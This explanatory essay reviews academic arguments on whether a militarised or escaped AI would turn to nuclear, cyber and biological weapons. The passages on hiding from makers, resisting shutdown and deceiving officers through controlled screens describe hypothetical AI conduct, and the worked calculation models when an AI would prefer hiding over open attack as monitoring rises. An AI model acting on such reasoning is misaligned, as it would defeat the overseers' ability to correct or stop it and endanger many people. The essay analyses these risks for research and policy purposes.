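# How a militarised AI could use cyber, nuclear and biological weapons

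## What is a militarised AI, and who linked it to cyber, nuclear and biological weapons?

A militarised AI is an AI that creates or adopts means of killing or coercing opponents and plans for victory over its rivals. Some writers on AI risk expect such an AI, whether it fights for a state or for itself, to turn first to existing weapons, above all cyber, nuclear and biological ones. The idea concerns future systems and rests on argument rather than experiment. It developed through a 2016 paper, a 2018 book chapter, a 2020 draft and a 2022 journal article, and each later work borrows something from the one before and changes it slightly.

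### The terms

Most of this literature is about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. No known system fits that description. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still call it a theoretical possibility, and they separate it from artificial general intelligence, which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. General intelligence might lead quickly to superintelligence if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. (The philosopher David Thorstad, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues against that step.)

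An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend, whether or not it is hostile. Trainers reward a system for its behaviour and mostly cannot see the reasons behind it. Many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so the system may act quite differently once it is in use. Rendall and colleagues worry most that a misaligned AI would use up things people need while pursuing its own goals.

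The usual explanation for why an AI with an arbitrary aim would seek power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. An AI meant to prove theorems and an AI meant to cure diseases would both do better with more computing power and money, and both would fail if somebody switched them off or rewrote their goals. So each has a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, even though nobody asked it to. Stephen Omohundro made the argument in 2008. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom listed five such means: preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. How strongly this reasoning applies to real systems is open to dispute. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought the evidence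 gave little ground for great confidence either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses no existential risk.

The last term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let a state or an AI dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats the expectation that powerful AI will bring such an advantage as a distinct school of thought. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two degrees of it for a state. With what they call subnuclear dominance, a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. With a "strategic monopoly", its rivals could no longer rely on their nuclear arsenals to protect them.

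### Why an ambitious AI might arm itself

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, applied instrumental convergence to war. They define militarisation as making tools that can "kill the opponent or change his will without negotiations" and adopting the strategic postures involved in trying to win a contest for global domination. The definition draws on Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century theorist of war, whom they read as treating war as a way to reach one's goals by power instead of negotiation. On this view, the instruments of war can include disinformation and cyberattacks as well as tanks and bombs, and neither the hardware nor the number of dead makes something a war.

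Turchin and Denkenberger start from an AI with unbounded goals, meaning goals that have no limit in space or time, or that at least cover the whole surface of the Earth. Their example is "Create as many happy people as possible", a goal the AI could never finish. They argue that such an AI would face many opponents who could block its goal. Its makers might switch it off. Nation states hold most of the world's power and would have to lose some of it. Other research teams might build a competitor, and other AIs might already be running. Turchin and Denkenberger also include hypothetical enemies, among them aliens and AIs that do not exist yet. The AI therefore acquires a sub-goal of gaining power over its opponents, which gives it a reason to build whatever it needs to defeat them.

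Even a benevolent AI would face much of the same pressure, because it would want to reach everyone on Earth, if only to protect them from other AIs, and would meet the same rivals. An AI that was not a single-minded maximiser would, in their view, either lose to one that was or adopt military goals until the conflict ended, much as civilians put on uniform in wartime. Solving the alignment problem would not remove the pressure either, because the owners of an AI that did exactly what they wanted might well want to dominate others with it.

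How much of this holds depends first on whether the rivals are close. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times within one year, about eight hours would separate the first from the second. They concede that most AI teams are not working on general intelligence. With ten serious teams, the gap would be about a month, and a fast-improving AI might do a lot in that time to prevent a second from appearing. A first AI with that lead would have much less need to fight.

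Turchin and Denkenberger cite a 2016 model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which rational agents trade and cooperate as long as that gains them more than taking resources by force. Under that model, an AI would militarise only where force gains it more. Turchin and Denkenberger believe a contest for the whole world is such a case, but they don't estimate the resources either course would require. They also quote Clausewitz's warning that war always turns out harder than expected.

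The definition is also broad. Their examples of how an AI might deal with competing research teams include erasing hard drives and making late-night phone calls to intimidate researchers. Both fit the definition, so an AI could militarise in this sense without using nuclear or biological weapons. The claim that an ambitious AI would militarise is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it would use such weapons, and support for the first claim does not carry over to the second.

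### Where the list of three weapons comes from

As early as 2016, *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016), a paper on how somebody might deliberately create a malevolent AI, mentioned nuclear arsenals, cyber weapons and an engineered disease within a few lines of one another. But the passage opens by saying that such an AI is very unlikely to use weapons against people unless every other option has failed. Turchin and Denkenberger left out this condition when they summarised the passage two years later. In their version, an AI is unlikely to build its own military infrastructure and will probably seize existing nuclear weapons or make small, sophisticated weapons, perhaps biological ones.

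Their own version of the list, in a 2018 chapter, concerns what they call a young AI, one that is early in its rise and not yet superintelligent. It would have little time to plan, so it would tend towards simple and brutal actions, namely provoking a nuclear war, making a fairly simple biological weapon, and releasing a computer virus. The young AI would stage a global catastrophe to stop new rivals from appearing, which makes sense only if it already had a safe location and an independent source of energy. They add that an AI with more advanced technology of its own could probably win without killing anyone. In the chapter, the three weapons are therefore what an AI resorts to while it is still weak. The possible instruments for any AI that fights for world domination, discussed elsewhere in the chapter, also include doomsday devices, nanoweapons and the mass rewriting of human preferences.

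Draper (2020) generalised this in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, a draft he posted for comment. He credits Turchin and Denkenberger with the view that a militarised superintelligence "would most likely adopt and develop usage of existing technology", giving cyber, nuclear and biotech weapons as examples. No sentence in their chapter is as sweeping. In the journal version, *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) shortened the statement to a clause. After quoting the 2018 definition of militarisation, they add, outside the quotation marks, "including the use of biotech, cyber, and nuclear weapons". A hurried reader could easily mistake the three weapons for part of the definition.

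So over four years, a remark about a weak and hurried AI became a remark about a superintelligence. Some of the change is only in the wording. Draper writes of a "young" superintelligence and explains that, if progress is slow, it "will not be superintelligent immediately", so the term includes systems that are not yet superintelligent. The 2022 article keeps "young" but omits the explanation. The difference still matters because the argument that an AI would use these three weapons is strongest for a moderately capable AI, one that can plan and deceive but can't invent better weapons. Tests on current models are also far more relevant to such an AI than to a superintelligence.

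In their 2022 article, Carayannis and Draper give little detail about the weapons they list, and they discuss nuclear weapons the most. They suggest that an AI could wage total war by using nuclear weapons directly or by taking over "dead man" systems, which some states have built to retaliate even if an attack destroys their leadership. They also worry that a nuclear power might strike first at a country close to building a superintelligence, and they name Kashmir and the Korean peninsula as places where war might turn nuclear.

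They say less about cyber weapons. They write that hidden capabilities could make a surprise attack succeed, which could tempt a nervous rival to move first, and that an AI might use cyberwarfare to gain power over states. They have drafted a convention under which states would renounce both cyberweapons and superintelligence weapons, to accompany the peace treaty that is their main concern.

Carayannis and Draper say almost nothing about biological weapons. They point to the existing Biological Weapons Convention, note that it has 183 member states, and remark that breaches between states are rare. They do not discuss how an AI would get such a weapon or what it would gain from one. That is a reasonable choice in an article written to promote a treaty, but it means the article gives no independent reason to group the three weapons together. They may well differ in how easily an AI could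 use them and in what it would gain by doing so.

### Fighting for a state and fighting for itself

Draper's more useful contribution is the distinction between ASI-enabled war, in which a state uses an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to fight for global domination, and ASI-directed war, in which the AI fights on its own behalf. The plainer terms AI-enabled war and AI-directed war make the same distinction without assuming that the system is superintelligent. In AI-enabled war the danger comes from a government and its aims, whereas AI-directed war presupposes that human control over the AI has failed.

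Rendall and colleagues, who approach the subject from international relations, make a similar distinction. A state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy and put itself at the top, or a superintelligence that escaped control could take that position.

One kind of war can turn into the other. Carayannis and Draper imagine politicians who press programmers to change a civilian system's goals to favour their own country. The hurried changes leave the goals inconsistent and make the system distrust the people who changed them. The system fights for the state at first but later turns on it, perhaps when the government tries to restrain it during the war. This scenario rests on several layers of speculation, including that a kind of machine nobody has built would lose trust in people.

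Turchin and Denkenberger reach a similar conclusion with a stronger argument. They argue that an AI in revolt has to escape its makers and improve itself at the same time, and that these tasks conflict. It needs to be small, agile and focused on the outside world to escape, but improving itself requires a larger program that spends long periods focused on its own workings. An AI that works with its owners avoids this conflict, has fewer enemies, and can be restarted when it stalls. They conclude that projects in which humans and an AI seek power together, most probably military projects, would outpace AIs that rebel, and that the AI could still turn on its partners after they had won. If they are right, the AI-enabled kind of war is more likely to come first.

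In practice the biggest difference between the two is access. A state already owns weapons, has lawful authority over them, and employs people who carry out its orders, so it can place an AI inside that structure. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, an advanced military AI might then handle war planning, direct control of forces (including nuclear weapons), early warning and second-strike systems, the development and manufacture of new weapons, and cyber weapons. A false alarm, a wrong command passed down the line, or advice to strike now or lose forever could be enough to make this arrangement fail, even without a break-in.

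An AI acting alone starts with none of that. It would have to break into other people's networks, deceive or persuade the people in charge, or pay others to act for it, while its makers and several governments had good reason to stop it. Its disadvantage compared with a government's AI is greatest for nuclear weapons, which a few states hold and guard closely. The disadvantage is smaller for biological weapons, because a state that keeps to the Biological Weapons Convention has none and has no lawful authority to make them. That state's AI would have no stockpile to take over, though it could call on government laboratories and scientists.

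## Why would an AI take up existing weapons rather than invent new ones or avoid force?

The argument that an AI would use existing weapons depends on the AI being weak. An AI that could invent better weapons, or get its way without force, would have little use for a missile. Turchin and Denkenberger accept this, so they apply the argument only to a young AI. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, a companion to their chapter on military AI, they put the abilities of such a system slightly above the human level. It can already improve itself, but it has little time and must survive before it can do anything else.

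### The argument, premise by premise

Put together from the two works, the argument has six premises:

1. The AI's goal is so large or so open-ended that people and other AIs stand in its way.
2. Its owners, a government or a rival AI may stop it soon.
3. It cannot yet build technology advanced enough to win without mass killing.
4. It has no time to search for the best plan, so it settles for a crude one that takes less computation to work out.
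5. Provoking a nuclear war, making a fairly simple biological weapon and releasing a computer virus are crude plans of this kind.
6. The AI would come through the resulting catastrophe better placed than its rivals.

An escaped AI would be under time pressure partly because people could try to stop it. Its owners would probably still have its source code, so they could run a second copy and set it to hunt the first. Governments might shut down the internet, cut off the electricity or even launch nuclear strikes. Other projects would also be close to finishing their own AIs, and a global catastrophe could stop many of those projects at once.

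The claim that these plans are simple has the least support. To provoke a nuclear war, an AI would have to predict how several governments would behave under stress, yet Turchin and Denkenberger also suggest that a young AI might understand human psychology badly. Such an AI could easily misjudge a crisis. Also, only the nuclear weapons in this scenario are already built. The AI would have to write the computer virus and make the biological weapon itself, so "existing" there refers only to the kind of weapon and the knowledge behind it.

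### Speed and the number of rivals

How pressed for time the AI is depends largely on how long it needs to pull decisively ahead and how soon the next project succeeds. In the companion paper, Turchin and Denkenberger guess that about 100 teams are working on general AI, evenly spread over two years, which puts about seven days between one success and the next. The eight-hour gap in their chapter comes from assuming 1,000 teams within a single year. Both figures are rough guesses.

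If the first AI needed three months to pull ahead and a new AI started every seven days, it would face about a dozen rivals by the end of that time. With only ten teams spread over the same two years, it would face one. If it needed only a month, it would probably face no rival in the ten-team case.

A short gap is dangerous only if the follower can catch up. A rival that starts a week later also has to test its improvements, so it may stay a week behind. Turchin and Denkenberger report that Bostrom expects the leader's advantage to grow because further improvement gets easier, whereas Yampolskiy has argued that intelligence may grow only logarithmically, which would shrink the gap. If the gap shrinks, several AIs of similar strength could appear. Turchin and Denkenberger expect those AIs to put more into destructive hardware and less into subtle ways of changing people's minds.

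Slow progress keeps the AI from inventing better weapons and lets rivals catch up, which supports the argument that it would use existing weapons. But slow progress may also give the AI years to find a better plan, which weakens the argument. The argument is strongest when the AI improves too slowly to leave its rivals behind but faces an immediate threat.

### Winning with new technology

Turchin and Denkenberger say that earlier writers typically assumed the first superintelligence would be overwhelmingly stronger than any rival. They attribute this view to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk. On this view, rapid self-improvement widens the leading AI's advantage until it can win with very little visible force. The AI might, for instance, use clouds of microscopic robots to disarm nuclear weapons. They say most authors would not call this military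 action, because nobody would see an army or notice any harm.

Turchin and Denkenberger reply that a nuclear power would regard losing its arsenal this way as an act of war, however peaceful it looked. Their more substantial point is that an AI would gain overwhelming superiority only under particular assumptions about how fast it improves and how far behind the other teams are. States are also adopting AI and cyber weapons, so they may be harder to overpower than Yudkowsky's scenario supposes. Turchin and Denkenberger think that a smaller difference in power could make the conflict more violent.

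The two sides are mostly describing different moments. Turchin and Denkenberger agree that an AI with its own nanotechnology could probably win without killing anyone, but they question whether it would get that far before it had to fight. The nanotechnology is also hypothetical. If it proved impossible, or needed years of laboratory work that more thinking could not shorten, even an AI far smarter than people might depend on existing weapons for a long time.

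### Staying hidden, or being given control

Pistono and Yampolskiy give a different reason for an AI to avoid open force, which is that armies and attacks are hard to hide and give people time to organise a defence. They think people resort to force irrationally because of their evolutionary past, which a malevolent AI would not share. The AI they describe would sell cheap services to companies, build a network of firms whose employees did not know who was in charge, and lobby for favourable laws. It might dominate markets this way within a decade.

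They do say that an AI could exploit security failings around existing nuclear weapons, and that this would be much easier than announcing and launching a deliberate attack on humanity. That comparison does not show that existing weapons are easier to use than new ones are to build. They also suggest that an AI that wanted to exterminate people could use a newly designed disease combined with hypothetical nanobots. Their paper therefore only partly supports the idea that an AI would prefer existing weapons.

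An AI might also gain control without seeking it. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, argues that the people who run AI systems already do for them much of what instrumental convergence predicts the AIs would do for themselves. Companies protect their models from interference, buy computing power for them and keep improving them. They do this for their own reasons, but they also hand over more and more decisions as they do it. Estep thinks this could gradually, and perhaps completely, transfer control from people to AI. The companies' behaviour is easy to observe, but the claim that they will keep delegating until people have lost control is a forecast.

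Turchin and Denkenberger agree with Pistono and Yampolskiy that an escaped AI would naturally hide first and gather resources. The two pairs disagree about how long it could do this, largely because they differ on how soon somebody would find or overtake it. Building a commercial empire might take ten years, but Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that the next AI would be only seven days away.

### A worked comparison

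A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the risk of shutdown affects the choice. Suppose an AI can follow a hidden plan that takes 24 months or an open attack that takes one month. If nobody shuts the AI down first, the hidden plan succeeds 80% of the time. The attack succeeds only 20% of the time, because everybody notices it and many people resist.

Let *q* be the chance that somebody shuts the AI down in any month. The AI survives *n* months with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, so its overall chance of success is 0.8 × (1 − *q*)^24 with the hidden plan and 0.2 × (1 − *q*) with the open attack.

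| Chance of shutdown per month (illustrative) | Hidden plan succeeds | Open attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 20% |
| 5% | 23% | 19% |
| 6% | 18% | 19% |
| 10% | 6% | 18% |

Hiding and attacking are equally good plans for the AI at a monthly risk of about 5.9%. Hiding is better below that level and attacking is better above it, even though the attack would fail more than four times in five. This is only because the higher risk makes hiding so much worse.

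The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Vigilance that raises the risk of shutdown would probably also make an attack harder. If it halved the attack's success rate to 10%, the break-even point would rise to about 8.6% a month.

The AI might also be able to make a deal instead of fighting. Suppose it values complete victory at 1, shutdown at 0, and a reliable deal that leaves it running with limited influence at 0.3. The open attack is never worth more than 0.2, so the AI would never choose it. It would stick to the hidden plan while the monthly risk stayed below about 4%, and take the deal if the risk were higher. Closer monitoring therefore pushes this AI towards accepting the deal, whereas it would push the AI towards attack if no deal were available.

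### Does instrumental convergence produce a drive to arm?

In the calculation, arming is a choice with drawbacks. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a stronger tendency to arm, a "militarization drive", which they derive from instrumental convergence. Philosophers disagree about how much one can conclude from instrumental convergence.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeed. He argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

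The same reasoning applies to weapons, though Thorstad does not extend it to them himself. The usefulness of weapons to an AI does not show that it would acquire them, let alone use them to kill millions of people. A seriously misaligned AI might lack the scruples that stop Thorstad. He replies that the known examples of misaligned goals fall far short of what the argument needs, and that language models understand moral objections well. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do while pursuing a goal with real tools.

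Some researchers have tried to prove that agents normally seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simple example, an agent can switch itself off or enter one of two rooms, each with several places to go. If it switches itself off, it stays in that one state permanently, while a room leaves it some choices. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among these states, most of those that make one option better than the other favour entering a room. Turner and colleagues infer that agents will generally resist shutdown. They also conjecture that such agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others.

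Thorstad answers that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that the conjecture about resources has little argument behind it. He also replaces the "off" state in the example with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would now choose to enter the network. If a clever agent would see that these states are all much alike and treat them like being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. The shuffled rewards are also weak evidence about an agent whose values come from training. As an analogy, Thorstad doubts that he could easily have grown up preferring to rob an old lady rather than help her across the street.

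The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is also sceptical. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports his finding that randomly selected desires bias an agent towards preserving its desires and keeping its choices open, but guarantee neither. He does not find that the agent is more likely than not to promote its own survival. That weakens the young-AI argument, in which the threat of shutdown is one reason the AI hurries.

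Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the claim that they would. He measures power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities over them, that an agent can bring about. If an agent could get the same result as being shut down by staying on and doing nothing, then staying on only adds to its options, so a rational agent would generally prefer it. This argument leaves out the risks a hunted AI would take by resisting or hiding to stay on.

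Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that would be happy with all but one outcome should take the first option, which guarantees it a good result, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants one particular outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Highly destructive weapons seem closer to the first option, because it is easier to destroy a rival's project than to bring about a particular future. They would suit an AI whose main aim was to prevent something.

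Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about an agent's behaviour when the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. That prospect would tempt most agents unless their situation was already very good or seeking power had serious drawbacks. In a world with many powerful actors, instrumental convergence may predict relatively little. This is a problem for the young-AI argument, because the many strong rivals who make weapons seem necessary also make absolute power less likely.

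Turchin and Denkenberger can reply that their argument doesn't require most AIs to want power. They claim that only an AI that aims at global domination will achieve it, so a few ambitious systems could matter more than all the rest. They also argue that weapons could strengthen an AI's bargaining position even if it never planned to use them. But this reply depends on some AI being able to achieve domination by force. If none can, ambition may only lead an AI into a ruinous fight.

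Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to arm when it expects to gain more than it loses, as in the model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares. This doesn't establish a drive to arm regardless of the losses, but the weaker conclusion is still worrying. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

The theory of instrumental convergence fits current systems imperfectly. Estep points out that large language models have no single final goal and instead serve the passing goals of many users. He thinks their reported attempts at self-preservation come from imitating human behaviour in the training text. If he is right, those reports are poor evidence for the theory, although imitated resistance could do as much damage as planned resistance. He accepts that military use might give a model something like a final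 goal, such as an instruction to win a battle with the resources available.

### When a military hands over the weapons

An AI with a military partner might not need to seize weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI that works with its owners, most likely a military, to outpace one that has to fight its owners while improving itself. A government might also take over a civilian project once its military value became clear, as the United States did with civilian research at the start of the Manhattan Project.

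The claim about speed is plausible, but it covers only the drawbacks of rebellion and omits those of cooperation. A military has to approve spending, test systems and decide what to trust them with, all of which takes time. Competition might weaken these checks. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem in which a character predicts that the superpowers will build ever larger strategic computers. The character expects parliaments to lose their say, because if one side's parliament stops to debate its computer's demands, the other side gains the lead. The incentive is real, although a novel cannot show that this will happen.

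In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger noted that companies were ahead of governments in AI design. In August 2026 Estep wrote that US military and intelligence agencies were using systems based largely on models from the biggest AI companies. The agencies and companies therefore already have a kind of partnership, though mostly as customers and suppliers. Estep thinks this arrangement prevents any single overriding goal from taking up a large share of the models' computing power.

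A partnership like this would make several of the young-AI premises unnecessary. The AI would use existing weapons because its partner already had them, so it would not have to be desperate or lack the time to plan something less crude. It might not have to want power either, since officers could give it more control for helping them win. Turchin and Denkenberger worry that such a system would be better at violence than at negotiation and would come to favour violence as a way to solve problems. How much harm it could do would depend on its authority, because it would need people to act on its advice unless officers had let it control weapons directly.

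## What makes a weapon system open to use by an AI?

A weapon's exposure is the extent to which an AI could bring about its use through software, persuasion or hired help. Exposure alone does not make a weapon useful. An AI might easily deface a website, for example, but gain nothing by it. An ambitious AI would look for an amplifier, which is a weapon that lets it produce large physical or political effects even if it has few physical means of its own.

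Writers who expect an AI to seize power often don't discuss what would make a weapon system open to use by one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six kinds of risk step by step from hazard to harm. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically leave out the physical steps and treat catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence. Chin's own pathway for that case comes from a work of fiction. Leaving out the steps may be excusable for a superintelligence, whose methods nobody can predict, but it is harder to excuse for a weaker AI that has to rely on existing weapons.

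### Seven properties

No single source lists all the factors that determine how open a weapon system is to use by an AI. This table combines points from several works with standard reasoning about deterrence, which means preventing an attack by credibly threatening to retaliate.

| Property | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether software reaches the weapon | An AI acts through software, so it needs a person or a robot for everything else. |
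| How many people must act, and whether an AI could deceive them | Each of them might refuse, notice something odd or report it. |
| Whether the weapon needs scarce material or physical skill | Good advice supplies neither. |
| How fast it works | A slow weapon gives people time to find the AI and shut it down. |
| How hard the attack is to trace | Victims cannot retaliate against an attacker they cannot identify. |
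| Whether its user can aim it and stop it | A weapon that spreads or escalates may destroy what the AI wanted to keep. |
| Whether its use would harm the AI's power supply and hardware | An AI without electricity or chips cannot enjoy a victory. |

The last two properties mostly affect whether an AI would want to use the weapon, not whether it could. They still matter, because an AI that planned ahead would avoid even an easily accessible weapon if using it would wreck the AI's own data centres, though an AI that planned badly might still use it.

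Software access matters most where an attack needs nothing else. Chin notes that a cyberattack can in theory run without any human involvement, though the harm depends on the target. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, citing Dubber and Lazar, reports that software agents have other advantages in cyberspace, such as the ability to copy themselves. Outside cyberspace, an AI needs some control over physical equipment. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, writes that an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity: the objective of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people to support it. His team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. But extinction is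 a much harder goal than a single use of a weapon, and an AI could do terrible damage even if it could not keep running without people.

Requiring several people to agree before a weapon is used protects it only if they judge independently. Suppose five people must all agree and an AI has a 50% chance of deceiving each one. If they check separately, it deceives all five about 3% of the time. If they all rely on the same screen and the AI controls what appears on it, the chance could be as high as 50%. This is one reason to ask what information reaches the people who could stop a nuclear launch, as well as how many of them there are.

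*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how cheaper AI might spread dangerous weapons, distinguishes weapons whose cost lies mainly in expertise from those whose cost lies mainly in physical materials. AI can supply expertise, but it cannot remove the cost of enriching nuclear material or running a large factory. The distinction is sound for anyone building a weapon, but an AI that gained control of a finished one would avoid those costs.

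The essay's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that failed to make biological weapons despite having plenty of money. The essay attributes the failure to the cult's poor understanding of what it was working with, and infers that technical help would have made its weapons vastly more lethal. Nobody can test that inference. Some of what the cult lacked may have been tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

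Speed matters mainly while people can still stop the AI. In a reply to Vermeer, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI already in control would be in no hurry, because people who had lost control would probably never regain it. That may be true, but it assumes control that an AI still fighting for power would not yet have.

An AI that nobody can identify escapes retaliation, but it will struggle to make credible demands. Anonymity is therefore more useful to an AI that wants to destroy something than to one that wants to coerce somebody.

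If an AI cannot stop its autonomous weapons, the weapons might keep fighting after the AI halts, so defenders might not end an attack by switching it off. Turchin and Denkenberger think it quite plausible that a self-improving AI would halt because of bugs, logical problems or unforeseen results of its own development.

### Operating a weapon, recruiting people, or helping them

An AI could operate a weapon itself, persuade or pay people to use it, or help people who already want to use it. Discussions of AI and weapons often fail to distinguish these three routes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence*, an overview for policymakers, lists the integration of AI into command procedures, cyberattacks on arsenals and AI-generated disinformation among the sources of nuclear risk. Integration might let an AI operate weapons, or only advise the officers who do. Disinformation influences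 the people who decide whether to use the weapons. A safeguard against one of these routes could easily fail to stop the others.

To operate a weapon, an AI needs access to its controls. The AI might break in, or a government might give it access, as in AI-enabled war. If a government gives it access, many of the weapon's protections against outsiders no longer apply.

An AI doesn't need access to the controls itself if it can recruit people who have it. Those people don't have to know whom they are working for, just as the employees in Pistono and Yampolskiy's hidden business network would not know. An officer who acts on a false warning, for example, may believe that he is defending his country. However, anyone the AI approaches may become suspicious and report it.

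An AI needs no goal of its own to help somebody who already wants to attack, because the attacker supplies the intention and does the physical work. Chin classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks this way, with humans as the attackers, whereas in cyberattacks the attacker may be a person, an AI or both. *AI and Cheap Weapons* also treats AI mainly as a source of expertise when it discusses existing weapons. It later discusses AI as an attacker in its own right, in its sections on superintelligence and weapons that nobody has built yet.

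Much of the evidence about current systems concerns this kind of help. Researchers measure uplift, which is how much using an AI improves people's performance on a task relative to a comparison group. A study that finds uplift shows that the AI could make a willing attacker more capable, but not that the AI would want an attack, or that it could find a willing person and keep them working towards its own goal. A study that finds no uplift among beginners also provides little evidence about what an AI could do if it could hire experts.

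Defences against an AI attacker also differ from those against a human one. Chin lists customer identity checks among the measures against deliberate misuse. These checks can stop a terrorist from buying access to a model, but they would not stop an AI that was itself the attacker.

### Why one hard step can protect a weapon

If an attack needs several things to go right, an AI can be superb at most of them and still fail, so the properties in the table can't simply be added up. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by adapting a standard method from fields such as nuclear power. It divides an attack into necessary steps, estimates the chance of success at each step given success at the earlier ones, and multiplies these probabilities.

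Take an attack of any kind with three necessary steps, which succeed with made-up probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.3. The whole attack succeeds with probability

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

Now suppose that an AI raises the first probability from 0.2 to 0.9. The result is

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0135, or 1.35%.

Raising the first step's chance of success from 20% to 90% makes the attack 4.5 times as likely to succeed, but it still fails almost 99 times in 100. The middle step succeeds only 5% of the time, so the attack could not do better than that even if the AI made the first and last steps certain. Raising only the middle step to 90% would bring the attack's chance of success to 5.4%, an 18-fold increase. Someone who tested the AI only on the first step might therefore badly overestimate how much the danger had changed.

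A bottleneck can also be defined by the resources a step takes, rather than by its low probability of success. Murray and colleagues cite work by Rodriguez and others, who use the term for any step that takes at least 10% of the resources an attack needs, and who then ask how much AI reduces that amount. A step that is slow and expensive but almost certain to work could be a bottleneck only under this second definition. AI help with such a step would save attackers time and money and perhaps make attacks more frequent, without making each one more likely to succeed.

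A bottleneck also protects a weapon only if there is no way round it. Suppose the path through the bottleneck succeeds 0.3% of the time, and the AI finds a separate, independent path that succeeds 2% of the time. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.997 × 0.98), or about 2.3%, nearly all of it from the new path. This formula does not apply if both paths pass through the same difficult step, in which case Murray and colleagues calculate the shared step directly. They acknowledge that their models do not cover every possible path, but for simplicity they set the allowance for missing paths to zero. Their estimates could therefore be too low if an AI finds a path that nobody thought of.

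### What repeated attempts change

A 0.3% chance of success per try adds up over many tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over 100 tries, the improvement in the first step raises that chance from about 26% to about 74%. The last two rows of this table show the results under less convenient assumptions.

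| Chance of at least one success | First step at 0.2 | First step at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 0.3% | 1.35% |
| 100 independent tries | 26% | 74% |
| 100 tries that all face the same middle obstacle | 5% | 5% |
| No limit on tries, but a 20% chance of being stopped after each failure | 1.5% | 6.4% |

The tries are probably not independent, because they often have something in common. In the third row, 0.05 is the chance that anybody can pass the middle obstacle at all, perhaps because passing it depends on whether a defence has a certain flaw. All 100 tries fail if the flaw is absent, but at least one almost certainly succeeds if it is present, so the AI's skill at the first step makes almost no difference to the result. Copies of one AI model may have the same blind spots, which would have a similar effect.

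Shared causes make successes cluster but do not reduce their average number, so they do not simply make the world safer. If the first step has a 0.2 probability of success, 100 tries produce an average of 0.3 successes, whether or not the tries are independent. When the tries share an obstacle, usually none succeed, but an attacker who finds the flaw may succeed several times, possibly against many targets with the same defence.

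In the last row, a single attacker has a 20% chance of being stopped after each failure, so it gets about five tries on average rather than 100. The actual chance of being stopped will vary a great deal. An attacker can easily send another message, but it may be unable to try again after a failure that uses up equipment or exposes an accomplice. Defenders may also learn from a failed attack and make the next one harder.

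Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could strengthen the incentive to attack and also speed up the attacks. A hundred people who each try once may be much harder to stop than one person who tries a hundred times. The two numbers may also depend on the chance of success, because better odds could attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues say their model leaves this out.

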